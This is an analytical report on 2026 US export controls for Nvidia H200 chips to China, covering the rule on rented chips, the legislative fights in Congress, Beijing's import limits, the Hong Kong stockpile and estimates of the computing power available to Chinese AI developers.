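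A seller breaks the rule only if it knows, at the time of the sale, what the data center will do. Under the export regulations, a company also "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability and deliberately avoids finding out, so Nvidia could not safely ignore a customer with no obvious source of money and an office full of Chinese engineers. But Nvidia often sells to a server maker, which sells to a data center company, which rents to a reseller. A seller that far from the user can know very little without having avoided finding out. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires "robust due diligence" from data centers, factories and exporters, including on indirect ownership, which should make ignorance a less convincing defense.

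BIS also has few people to check any of this. In 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It may have added staff since then, but the November rule created two new kinds of application, and for each one someone has to investigate a foreign company's owners, its tenants and perhaps its tenants' customers.

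The Megaspeed case shows how long an investigation can take. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, reported by ABC News, Commerce began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and American agents inspected its sites with the Singapore police. The criminal investigation was still under way in November 2026.

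The departments involved do not fully agree. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. On November 16, the day BIS issued the rule, President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which BIS now has to enforce. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan.

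### Objections from industry and governments

The administration issued the 132-page rule without first asking for comments, so most formal objections have yet to appear. The law firm Morrison Foerster has already called the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier data center deployments "significant but contestable". Operators had relied on BIS's published opinions of 2009 and 2014 when they rented chips to Chinese companies. If BIS now treats some of those arrangements as violations, the operators could reasonably complain that it is punishing them for relying on its own opinions.

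Singapore's government was polite but plainly worried about the rule. A spokesperson said in a statement that Singapore is "a trusted international business hub" and does not condone companies that use their connection with Singapore to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The government also said it was discussing the rule with American officials and looking for ways to secure "trusted access for Singapore companies" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*).

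The second point is probably more important for Singapore. Garekar expects a two-tier market in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google get chips freely while local and other foreign operators need licenses. Even a Singaporean company with no Chinese customers would face a licensing burden that its American rivals avoid. American companies are easier to investigate and punish, as the administration could point out. But the rule also favors them in a fast-growing market, and governments in the region will probably think that is intentional.

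Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help with its investigation of suspicious server sales, despite repeated requests. That matters because American officials will need local police and company registries to find out who really owns a data center's tenants.

Malaysia has more to lose because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its government responded that data centers there must follow the American rules. Southeast Asia appealed to investors partly because it could serve both American suppliers and Chinese customers, as Wen's *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (2026) points out. The rule makes it much harder to keep serving both.

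Governments also have a reason to cooperate even if they disagree. Under the rule, Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, tougher licensing or a lower status under US export controls.

### Since publication

BIS has published an FAQ and instructions for the reports companies must file to use the American exemption, and warns that the instructions may change. Its website listed no amendment to the rule in early December. Wen reported that lawmakers were trying at the time to add several export control measures to the annual defense bill.

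SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to move their training to China and continue running finished models on chips abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. This would fit the rule's design, since a company can split the work of answering users among many small sites more easily than a training run. But the labs would need enough chips in China to train there, and Nvidia stopped shipping its licensed ones in the same month.

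## Conditional sale compared with a ban: the arguments

The Trump administration could have kept refusing nearly every license to sell H200s to China. Supporters of conditional sale say it serves American interests better than refusing licenses, while critics say it gives Chinese AI developers what they lack most. In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing a defense bill that would require BIS to deny licenses for Nvidia's stronger Blackwell chips but still let it license the H200.

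### One order under three policies

Suppose the internet company near Beijing now wants more H200s than a license allows. The figures are hypothetical:

- The company would buy 20,000 H200s at $30,000 each, and 1,000 fewer for every $1,500 added to the price. At $60,000 it would buy none.
- Only 10,000 H200s remain under the 50 percent cap, and BIS licenses all of them for this company.
- Nvidia charges $30,000, plus any part of the duty it can pass on. The customs value is also $30,000, so the duty is $7,500 per chip.

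| | Denial | Capped license | Capped license with tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed chips | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Price the buyer pays | No legal sale | $30,000 | $30,000 if Nvidia absorbs the duty, $37,500 if it passes it on |
| Duty paid to the government | $0 | $0 | $75 million |
| Nvidia's revenue after duty | $0 | $300 million | $225 million if it absorbs the duty, $300 million if it passes it on |
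| Most the buyer would pay for one more chip | About $60,000 | About $45,000 | About $45,000 |
| Further chips the buyer would want at $30,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The cap cuts the sale from 20,000 chips to 10,000 with or without the tariff. If Nvidia passes the duty on, the Chinese buyer wants only 15,000 chips, but that is still more than the cap allows. The same number of chips therefore goes to Beijing whether Nvidia or the buyer pays the $75 million. Nvidia has said it could not pass on the duty, so the case in which Nvidia pays is probably closer to what happened in 2026.

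The tariff would reduce the quantity sold if the cap were looser. Under a cap of 18,000 chips, the company would buy all 18,000 at $30,000 each but only 15,000 at $37,500. Officials could also drop the cap and rely on price alone. To limit this company to 10,000 chips, they would need a 50 percent duty, and Nvidia would have to pass all of it on to the buyer.

The policies also differ in what officials learn. A license application gives BIS the buyer's name, the data center's location and a list of intended remote users. The tariff adds a customs record of the shipment's date and value, but no information about who uses the chips later. Denial gives BIS no such records, but it makes violations easier to identify, because an H200 found in a Chinese data center is strong evidence of one. Once some H200s are legal there, an investigator first has to rule out a licensed shipment as the source.

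Smugglers have the most to gain under a ban. The first smuggled H200 would be worth almost $60,000 to the company, twice what a middleman might pay for it in a country where the sale is legal. After 10,000 licensed chips arrive, the next one is worth about $45,000, which halves the middleman's largest possible margin. The tariff doesn't change that margin as long as the cap is what limits how many licensed chips the company buys. With a looser cap, the company would have a reason to look for untaxed chips if Nvidia passed the tariff on to it.

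So the company may still get chips if the license is denied. If smugglers could deliver H200s for $54,000 each, the company would buy 4,000 of them if the license were denied. With the license, it would buy 10,000 legal chips and no smuggled ones, so the license would add 6,000 chips rather than 10,000. If smugglers could deliver any number at $45,000, the license would add none. Smugglers have to find sellers, forge papers and avoid arrest, so they probably can't supply nearly that many, and most licensed chips would add to the company's total.

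At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Licensing H200s would do little to reduce smuggling of Blackwell chips, because buyers who need the newer chip still could not get it legally.

### Keeping Chinese developers on American technology

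David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI when the policy changed, argued that the United States is better off with Chinese AI running on American chips than with China building its own, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026). He also expected this to preserve some leverage over Beijing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had put the idea more bluntly in July 2025, when he defended sales of the much weaker H20 by saying that officials wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack".

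This argument has some merit, because each program that a Chinese engineer writes for Nvidia's CUDA platform makes a later move to Huawei's chips more expensive. Engineers who use CUDA also find its faults and publish code for it, which helps Nvidia's other customers.

Critics doubt that Beijing will let Chinese companies become dependent on American chips. Khawam notes that Chinese officials have reportedly made companies buy domestic chips alongside American ones, and that a company that owns both has to pay engineers to support both. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media in January 2026 that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". He expected China to keep pursuing its own designs even if it bought Nvidia's chips.

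The best test of Sacks's case would be whether Chinese labs stop adapting their models to Huawei's chips after they receive H200s. If they keep doing that work and use the H200s as well, the sales will have given them more computing power without making them much more dependent on US chips.

### Slowing Chinese chipmakers

Huang has long argued that export controls help Nvidia's Chinese competitors. In Taipei in May 2025 he called the controls "a failure" and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. Sacks made a similar argument about Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer. A chipmaker that loses orders to Nvidia has less money for its next design and fewer customers to help it improve its software.

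Critics answer that production, rather than demand, limits Chinese chipmakers' sales. Suppose a Chinese chipmaker can supply the internet company with the equivalent of 5,000 H200s at a similar price. Under a ban, the company buys all 5,000 and wants more. If it also gets 10,000 licensed H200s, it still wants another 10,000 chips, so it buys the same 5,000 from the Chinese chipmaker. The chipmaker loses no orders, and the company has three times as much computing power as it would under the ban.

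The result changes if Chinese factories can supply 15,000 chips. The company would then buy 15,000 domestic chips if the license were denied, but only 10,000 if it had the licensed H200s. Chinese chipmakers would therefore lose 5,000 orders to the licensed sales.

So the argument for selling depends on whether Chinese chipmakers have chips they cannot sell, or would have them if American chips were available. In early 2026 they probably did not. Khawam estimated the most China could buy under the January cap at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, and said this was roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce that year. Even in a shortage, competition from the H200 could limit Huawei's prices and leave it less money for research. The argument would also become stronger as Chinese production grew.

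Senators from both parties wanted the government to study this question. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as Senator Jim Banks introduced it on April 30, would require the commerce secretary to report on whether China would "cease or reduce" its efforts to make its own AI chips if its companies could buy American ones. The secretary would also have to estimate, as far as possible, what Chinese AI could achieve with only Chinese-made chips and chipmaking machines.

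Critics of the sales often add that China will build substitutes whatever Washington does. Its government has said so for years and has spent heavily on the effort. This is a good answer to the claim that H200 sales would persuade Beijing to give up, but a weaker argument for a permanent ban. If China will eventually make enough good chips, a ban can only delay its AI developers, and the value of the ban depends on how long the delay lasts and what American companies do in that time.

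### Paying for American research

Advocates also say that Chinese customers help pay for the next generation of American chips. Nvidia spent $12.9 billion on research and development in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, about a tenth of its revenue. At the same share, its $2.4 billion of licensed China sales in the quarter to October 25, 2026, would have paid for about $240 million of research.

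That is a lot of engineers, but Nvidia might have hired them even without Chinese sales. Its data-center business earned $89 billion in the previous quarter alone, so it can presumably afford any research it thinks worthwhile. Chinese sales may not add to its revenue when manufacturing capacity is short, because Nvidia could use the same capacity to make other chips for customers elsewhere. The argument could be stronger for AMD, which is smaller.

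Nvidia has now stopped its licensed shipments, so its next few budgets will provide some evidence of how much its research depended on Chinese revenue. If it cancels projects or hires fewer engineers and cites lost Chinese sales as the reason, the advocates were right. If research spending keeps growing, the revenue probably mattered more to shareholders than to chip development.

### Computing power as the scarce input

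The main argument for denial is that Chinese developers have talented researchers, plenty of electricity and enough money, but too few good chips. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called limited access to advanced chips the "central bottleneck" keeping China from overtaking the United States in AI. At a meeting hosted by Tsinghua University in January 2026, Alibaba's leading AI scientist gave at most a 20 percent chance that the world's top AI company would be Chinese within five years, and mainly blamed the shortage of computing power (Khawam).

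Chinese researchers who want Beijing to allow more imports have a reason to stress the shortage. But an Alibaba scientist is unlikely to advertise his company's weakness without some basis, and his account fits what DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 about the chip embargo.

Khawam wrote in March 2026 that 900,000 H200-equivalents would be enough to train models at least as good as the best American ones at the time. This is plausible, because by the earlier estimate 10,000 H200s can perform 10^25 operations in about a month, so 900,000 could perform about 9 × 10^26 in the same time. But no single lab would get all the chips, many would be used to serve users, and leading American models have improved since March.

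Defenders of the sales can reply that American labs would stay ahead because the H200 is an older chip, and that Chinese labs have made very good models with few chips. The second point supports the critics at least as much, because a lab that does well with 2,000 chips may do much better with 20,000, unless its methods save computing power only at small scale.

It would help to know how much Chinese models improve when their developers get more chips. The clearest evidence would come from comparing a lab that received a large licensed shipment with a similar lab that did not. If the first lab pulled ahead over the next year, that would suggest computing power had been holding both back, while little change in the gap would suggest the critics have exaggerated how much a shipment matters.

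American companies disagree partly because their interests differ. Nvidia and AMD profit from selling to China, while AI developers compete with the Chinese labs that would use the chips. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." Some advocacy groups without chips or models to sell also favor tighter control. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who described AI chips as strategic technologies rather than "ordinary exports."

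### Whether the limits can hold

Lutnick told Congress in February 2026 that Nvidia "must live with" the license terms. If exporters and buyers obey those terms, conditional sale gives Chinese companies some chips while keeping those chips from the Chinese military. Critics do not believe the terms can do that. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security found "significant verification challenges" in the certifications, because buyers can move the chips after they arrive in China. They also pointed out that the most likely buyers have documented links to the Chinese military. The Pentagon lists Tencent, for example, as a Chinese military company.

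Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that no policy of selling AI chips to China can be "simultaneously permissive, implementable, enforceable, and protective of US national security" and concluded that the US government should ban all such sales.

McGuire is probably right that BIS cannot guarantee that no remote user inside China works for the military. But he holds conditional sale to a stricter standard than a ban, which also fails whenever smugglers succeed. A fairer comparison would be how many chips reach military users under each policy, but nobody seems to have a reliable count for either. If Beijing allowed inspections, officials could at least check whether a sample of licensed H200s was still with the approved buyer a year after delivery.

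### From GAIN AI to the defense bill

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to take some of these decisions away from the administration. They have mostly tried to attach their bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

| Bill | What it would do | Status on December 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China and other countries of concern | Dropped from the defense bill in 2025 |
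| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to review licenses for other advanced chips | In the final defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad | In the final defense bill |
| MATCH Act | Push allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking machines to China | In the final defense bill |

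The GAIN AI Act passed the Senate in 2025, but negotiators removed it from the final defense bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it. In January 2026, BIS adopted a milder version, requiring exporters to certify that Chinese orders would not delay American ones. BIS judges those certifications itself, and a later administration could drop the requirement without asking Congress.

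Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on December 18, 2025, according to FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). This was ten days after Trump announced the H200 policy. Mast's committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January.

Sacks agreed with a social media post that called the bill an assault on the president's authority. That objection is legally weak, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and presidents control exports mainly under laws that Congress passed. As Khawam points out, Congress has restricted technology exports to China before, when it moved commercial satellites to the stricter arms-export system in 1998.

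The Senate version of April 30, which shows what the sponsors originally wanted, would make BIS refuse every license for a data-center chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, the same ceiling as in the January rule. For such chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, the limit would be 4,800, so Nvidia could not design a new product to fit just under the higher limit. For the H200 and other older chips, BIS would have to send Congress the application and the proposed license 30 days before approving it. The H20 would also need this review, because the bill covers chips with memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more, and the H20 has 4,000.

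BIS would also have to certify that each sale would not harm the American lead in total installed computing power. Any H200 sent to China shrinks that lead a little, so under a strict reading, BIS could never certify a sale. The Senate version would also cancel existing licenses and block new ones until two weeks after the administration gave Congress a national AI strategy.

Lawmakers have since changed the bill. Under the version in the defense bill, the ban on Blackwell-class chips would last at least 18 months, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). If Trump signed the defense bill in December 2026, the minimum period would end in June 2028, about seven months before he leaves office.

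The ban would have little immediate effect on sales, since BIS already generally refuses Blackwell licenses for China. It would mainly prevent the president from offering Blackwell chips to Beijing in a trade deal. He already allowed H200 sales to China in December 2025.

The 30-day review would give Congress limited power over H200 sales. Both chambers would have to pass a resolution to stop a license, and the president could veto it. Congress has had a similar right over major arms sales for 50 years. Khawam reports that members have introduced about 300 resolutions against such sales and have never blocked a sale that way. The review would still inform lawmakers of each proposed sale, so they could ask about the buyer, and officials might drop an application they did not want to defend in public.

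McGuire told Reuters that the defense bill would also require Commerce to control remote access to AI chips through licenses (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). BIS created much of that control by regulation in November. Putting the control in statute would make it harder for a president to withdraw and for data center companies to challenge in court.

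The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips after they leave the United States, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. This could make smuggling riskier under any of the three policies, because a company in Malaysia could not move its chips to Shenzhen unnoticed. Tracking would not reveal who was using a chip over a network. On November 30, Nvidia said it would require AI cloud companies outside the United States to install Nvidia software that can track processors for government audits.

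Sacks and Huang want to slow Chinese chipmakers by taking away their customers. The MATCH Act would instead restrict the Dutch and Japanese machines those chipmakers need for production. It would give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules. Negotiators replaced a complete ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML get American permission first.

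### How the bills reached the final text

The House passed its defense bill on July 22, 2026, after lawmakers moved to include the three chip measures. Beijing had already denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or weaken them, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

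The same approach had worked against GAIN AI a year earlier, but by December the politics had changed. Huang had admitted to a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over Nvidia chips. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang told Congress that he had not shared sensitive information.

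At the December 3 hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said the main questions were how Huang had put national security at risk for profit and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill and accused Huang of now claiming to support it. Shortly before the hearing began, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, had given the last approval needed to add the three bills to the defense package.

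The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote on it that week, and The Business Times expected Congress to pass it within days. The bill would then go to Trump, who would have to veto the whole defense package to stop the chip provisions.

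## How many licensed chips reached China

Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, were $2.4 billion, or about 80,000 H200s if each sold for $30,000. American officials had reportedly licensed up to a million. Much of the difference arose because Beijing required its own approval for each purchase and allowed few. On November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips, and gave no reason.

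### Permission from two governments

The internet company near Beijing needs more than a BIS license to install its 10,000 H200s. It also needs approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, which decides each purchase separately, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. The company must tell officials how many chips it wants and why. It must also explain why a Chinese chip would not meet its needs, according to *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026).

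BIS is supposed to consider whether the chips could help the Chinese military and whether the sale would delay American orders. Chinese officials consider whether the sale would take business from Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, so they can reject a sale even when the US license application is strong.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government publishes its decisions on individual sales. Most of what outsiders know about deliveries comes from anonymous sources in news reports. The most reliable figures are the revenues Nvidia reports to investors.

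### From the first licenses to the first deliveries

The United States began approving H200 sales in early 2026, but China restricted purchases, so there was almost no trade for months. By May the United States had cleared about ten buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the online retailer JD.com, but Nvidia had still earned nothing from them. "We are uncertain whether any imports will be allowed into the country," Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that month, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

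Beijing's position began to soften in July. On July 8, The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s. Officials had not settled on a total, but it might be less than 200,000. According to *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026), that was less than half of what Chinese companies had asked for, which would put their requests above 400,000.

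Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found in mid-July that more buyers had licenses but deliveries were still negligible. An American official told Congress much the same at about that time. Nvidia's accounts are consistent with both reports, since licensed H200s brought in less than 1 percent of its data-center revenue in the quarter that ended on July 26.

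In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks. A few other Chinese technology companies could soon get similar shipments, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The week before, Lenovo and other Nvidia partners had told Chinese customers that they could resume ordering if the planning agency approved.

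In its forecast to investors later that month, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-center processors in China for the quarter ending October 25. It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there, which made up almost a third of the amount by which its total revenue beat the midpoint of its forecast.

By early November, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, one person told Reuters, whose report AsiaOne carried. Three people said small quantities had also arrived through intermediaries and indirect routes. Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports.

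### Why Beijing held back

China had discouraged purchases of the much weaker H20 a year earlier. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained "back doors" that would let outsiders track or disable it. Nvidia denied this. The Financial Times reported the next month that officials had begun steering companies away from the chip, partly because senior leaders felt insulted by Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

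In August 2025 Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved, Fortune reported. It sold about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of the November earnings call. Kress told investors on the call that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China (Motley Fool, *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)*, 2025). So weeks before President Trump announced the H200 policy, it was already clear that an American license would produce few sales without Beijing's support.

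Beijing raised cybersecurity concerns again in 2026. They have some basis, since American lawmakers have openly tried to require tracking of exported chips, most recently through the Chip Security Act. But security probably was not the main reason for Beijing's limits, because officials who believed H200s had back doors would be unlikely to let DeepSeek and ByteDance train their best models on them.

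The aim of protecting domestic chipmakers explains more of what Beijing did. Chinese officials feared that large imports of American processors would set back their long effort to build a chip industry. They planned to allow H200s for training AI models but ask companies to use Chinese processors first for inference (running finished models). This division makes sense because companies can spread inference over many weaker chips more easily than training, where Nvidia's lead is greatest.

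Beijing could not fully protect its chipmakers without holding back its AI companies. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai export-control lawyer, told the South China Morning Post that Chinese chips were unlikely to fill the country's shortage of computing power soon. Analysts quoted by Feng called the limited approvals a "middle-ground solution" that would buy time for domestic chipmakers.

Prices show how severe the shortage became. By the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, or about $107,000 per chip at 7 yuan to the dollar, including the rest of the server. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Chinese buyers clearly wanted more H200s than they could get, so weak demand does not explain the low deliveries.

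The shortage may also be weakening the preference for Chinese chips in inference. According to Liu's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*, the industry ministry had signaled by late September that it might let some companies buy Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, as AI firms struggled to run their chatbots and agents. This card is less powerful, is made for professional computers and complies with US export rules. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of them, with a combined list price above $35 billion. That is over ten times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales for the quarter, though orders may not result in deliveries, and these cards would also need Beijing's consent.

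### Why most of the chips were meant to stay in Hong Kong

Several reports in August said that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. The reported condition is not an American one. It would be strange for BIS to require this, because it presumes denial when a Chinese company wants H200s for a data center in Malaysia or any other foreign country.

Beijing set the condition that the chips be used outside the mainland, which in practice meant Hong Kong. The US allowed each company up to 100,000 H200s, according to the Financial Times. Chinese regulators let in about 10,000 per company and told buyers they could ship chips to Hong Kong and use them there, according to now Finance's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*. The regulators wanted to keep the chips off the mainland to support Chinese chipmakers.

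American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a shipment there can qualify for case-by-case review under the January policy, but Chinese regulators can treat the city separately from the mainland. ByteDance could therefore use H200s in Hong Kong with both governments' approval, and its engineers in Beijing could use them remotely.

Hong Kong, however, has too few suitable data centers for so many chips, and people in the industry worry about its power supply. If ten companies each kept 90,000 H200s there, the chips would need roughly 1,100 to 1,500 megawatts, in a city whose peak demand is around 10,000 megawatts. The companies therefore could not use most of that allowance unless Beijing relaxed its limits, which people familiar with the matter hoped it would do gradually.

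### Reconciling the figures

The published numbers measure different things, and some depend on assumptions. The revenue estimate below uses the hypothetical price of $30,000 and counts every licensed Hopper sale as an H200. It also assumes the previous quarter's sales had their highest possible value, about $890 million.

| What the figure measures | Number of H200s |
|---|---|
| American allowances, if ten companies each had the reported maximum | 1,000,000 |
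| Chinese companies' requests, by July | More than 400,000 |
| Total that Beijing was considering in July | Possibly under 200,000 |
| Nvidia's licensed sales in the six months to October 25, estimated from revenue | At most about 110,000 |
| Received by ByteDance and Tencent by mid-August | About 20,000 |
| Reported in storage in Hong Kong in early November | About 600,000 |

The sales and delivery figures are fairly consistent. If "several" companies means four to eight, they received 40,000 to 80,000 chips, while the revenue implies no more than about 110,000. Smaller buyers, or chips sold for use in Hong Kong, could explain the difference. If the price were instead $20,000 each, the six months of sales would come to about 165,000 H200s, still below the total that Beijing was considering.

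The Hong Kong stock of 600,000 H200s is much harder to reconcile with Nvidia's licensed sales to China over the six months. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion, more than five times those sales. If the sales had covered the whole stock, the average price would have been less than $5,500 per chip, which is below what an H200 probably costs to make.

The most likely explanation is that Nvidia had not sold most of the chips. A company normally records revenue when a customer takes control of the goods, so chips that Nvidia still owned would not appear in its sales, wherever it kept them. In August the Financial Times reported that Nvidia held about 500,000 H200s, mostly built for Chinese customers. Most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong three months later could be the same ones.

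The January policy weakens this explanation. To export the chips to Hong Kong legally, Nvidia would have had to bring them through the United States, pay the duty and name a buyer. Doing that for hundreds of thousands of chips would have been an expensive bet that Beijing would change its mind. Nvidia may have set aside some of the 600,000 chips for delivery through Hong Kong but not yet sent them. The two people who gave Reuters the number may also have overestimated it.

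Server makers or distributors are less likely to have bought the whole stock. Nvidia might have recorded some sales under another country if the buyer was based elsewhere. But Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-center revenue for the quarter, and $18 billion of H200s would have been a sixth of it. Investors would probably have noticed such a jump in sales of a chip two generations old.

Smuggling does not explain the stock well either. Smugglers do bring Nvidia chips into China, but they have little reason to leave 600,000 of them in warehouses when mainland buyers offer such high prices.

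Nvidia's later accounts could help settle the question. If an H200 costs a quarter of its $30,000 price to make, 600,000 of them would have cost about $4.5 billion. If Nvidia owns them and no longer expects to sell them, it will eventually have to write down their value, as it did with unsold H20s in 2025.

### Nvidia stops shipping

On November 17, 2026, Kress told investors that Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter included no licensed Hopper data-center products. AsiaOne quotes her as adding, "We are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China." She did not say why or whether the halt was permanent.

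The forecast alone would have been weak evidence, because Nvidia had also left China out of its August forecast and then sold $2.4 billion there. The second statement is stronger evidence because it describes what the company was doing at the time, rather than what it could safely promise investors.

One possible reason is that Beijing's limits had made further shipments pointless. If hundreds of thousands of H200s were already waiting in Hong Kong, Nvidia would have gained nothing by sending more and would have owed the 25 percent duty on each one. But Beijing was still letting in small batches, and Nvidia had just had by far its best quarter for licensed sales to China. If Nvidia wanted to keep that business, it could have continued to supply the buyers Beijing approved.

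Politics in Washington may also explain why Nvidia gave up those sales. The company disclosed the halt and a new board committee on national security policy, export controls and trade risk on the same day, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). BIS had issued its rule on rented chips the day before, and Congress was considering tighter controls. Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said on the call that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

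Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was the main advocate of the sales. He lobbied for months for the H200 policy, and in April 2026 he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country".

The $2.4 billion in sales that Nvidia gave up was about 2 percent of its revenue for the quarter, and the company raised its growth forecast for the following fiscal year on the same call. Directors worried about Congress, or about which customers might have military links, could remove much of the risk at little cost to shareholders.

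It seems less likely that Nvidia was running out of room under the American cap on H200 sales to China. Khawam estimated that the cap allowed China to buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents. Even if the entire Hong Kong stock counted toward the cap along with everything Nvidia had sold, the total would be about 710,000.

The evidence best fits a combination of the first two explanations, that Beijing kept the business small and that politics in Washington made it risky. If Nvidia still declined to ship after Beijing opened its market, the American risks would look decisive. If Nvidia resumed as soon as Beijing approved larger imports, the halt would look more like a response to unsold inventory.

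Nvidia does not appear to have announced a resumption by early December. Its statement covered only licensed Hopper products, so it did not rule out sales of the RTX Pro 5500. It also did not necessarily end H200 deliveries to the mainland. If server makers or Chinese customers own some of the chips in Hong Kong, those chips could still cross the border with Beijing's approval and under licenses BIS has already granted, without a new shipment from Nvidia.

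## How much computing power Chinese developers can get

By the end of 2026, Chinese developers will probably have access to about 4.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of the AI computing power in the United States. Licensed H200s account for about 2 percent of the Chinese total. The rest comes from earlier purchases, Chinese factories, smugglers and data centers abroad.

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured by its speed on 8-bit calculations. An H200 also counts as one, a B200 as about 2.3 and an H20 as 0.15. Like TPP, the unit does not account for memory or software, so it is a better guide to training models than to running them for users.

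### What they had at the end of 2025

The most complete count, Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (ChinaTalk, spring 2026), estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The table uses Zakaria's figures for everything except smuggling, for which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has a more detailed estimate than his 452,000.

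| Channel | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sales data from Nvidia and AMD |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Estimated shipments and rated speeds |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Known cases and black-market reports, scaled up for undetected trade |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Known sites, plus an allowance for unknown ones |

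These add up to about 3 million, 2 million of them in China. Google DeepMind alone probably had between 1 million and 2.5 million at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

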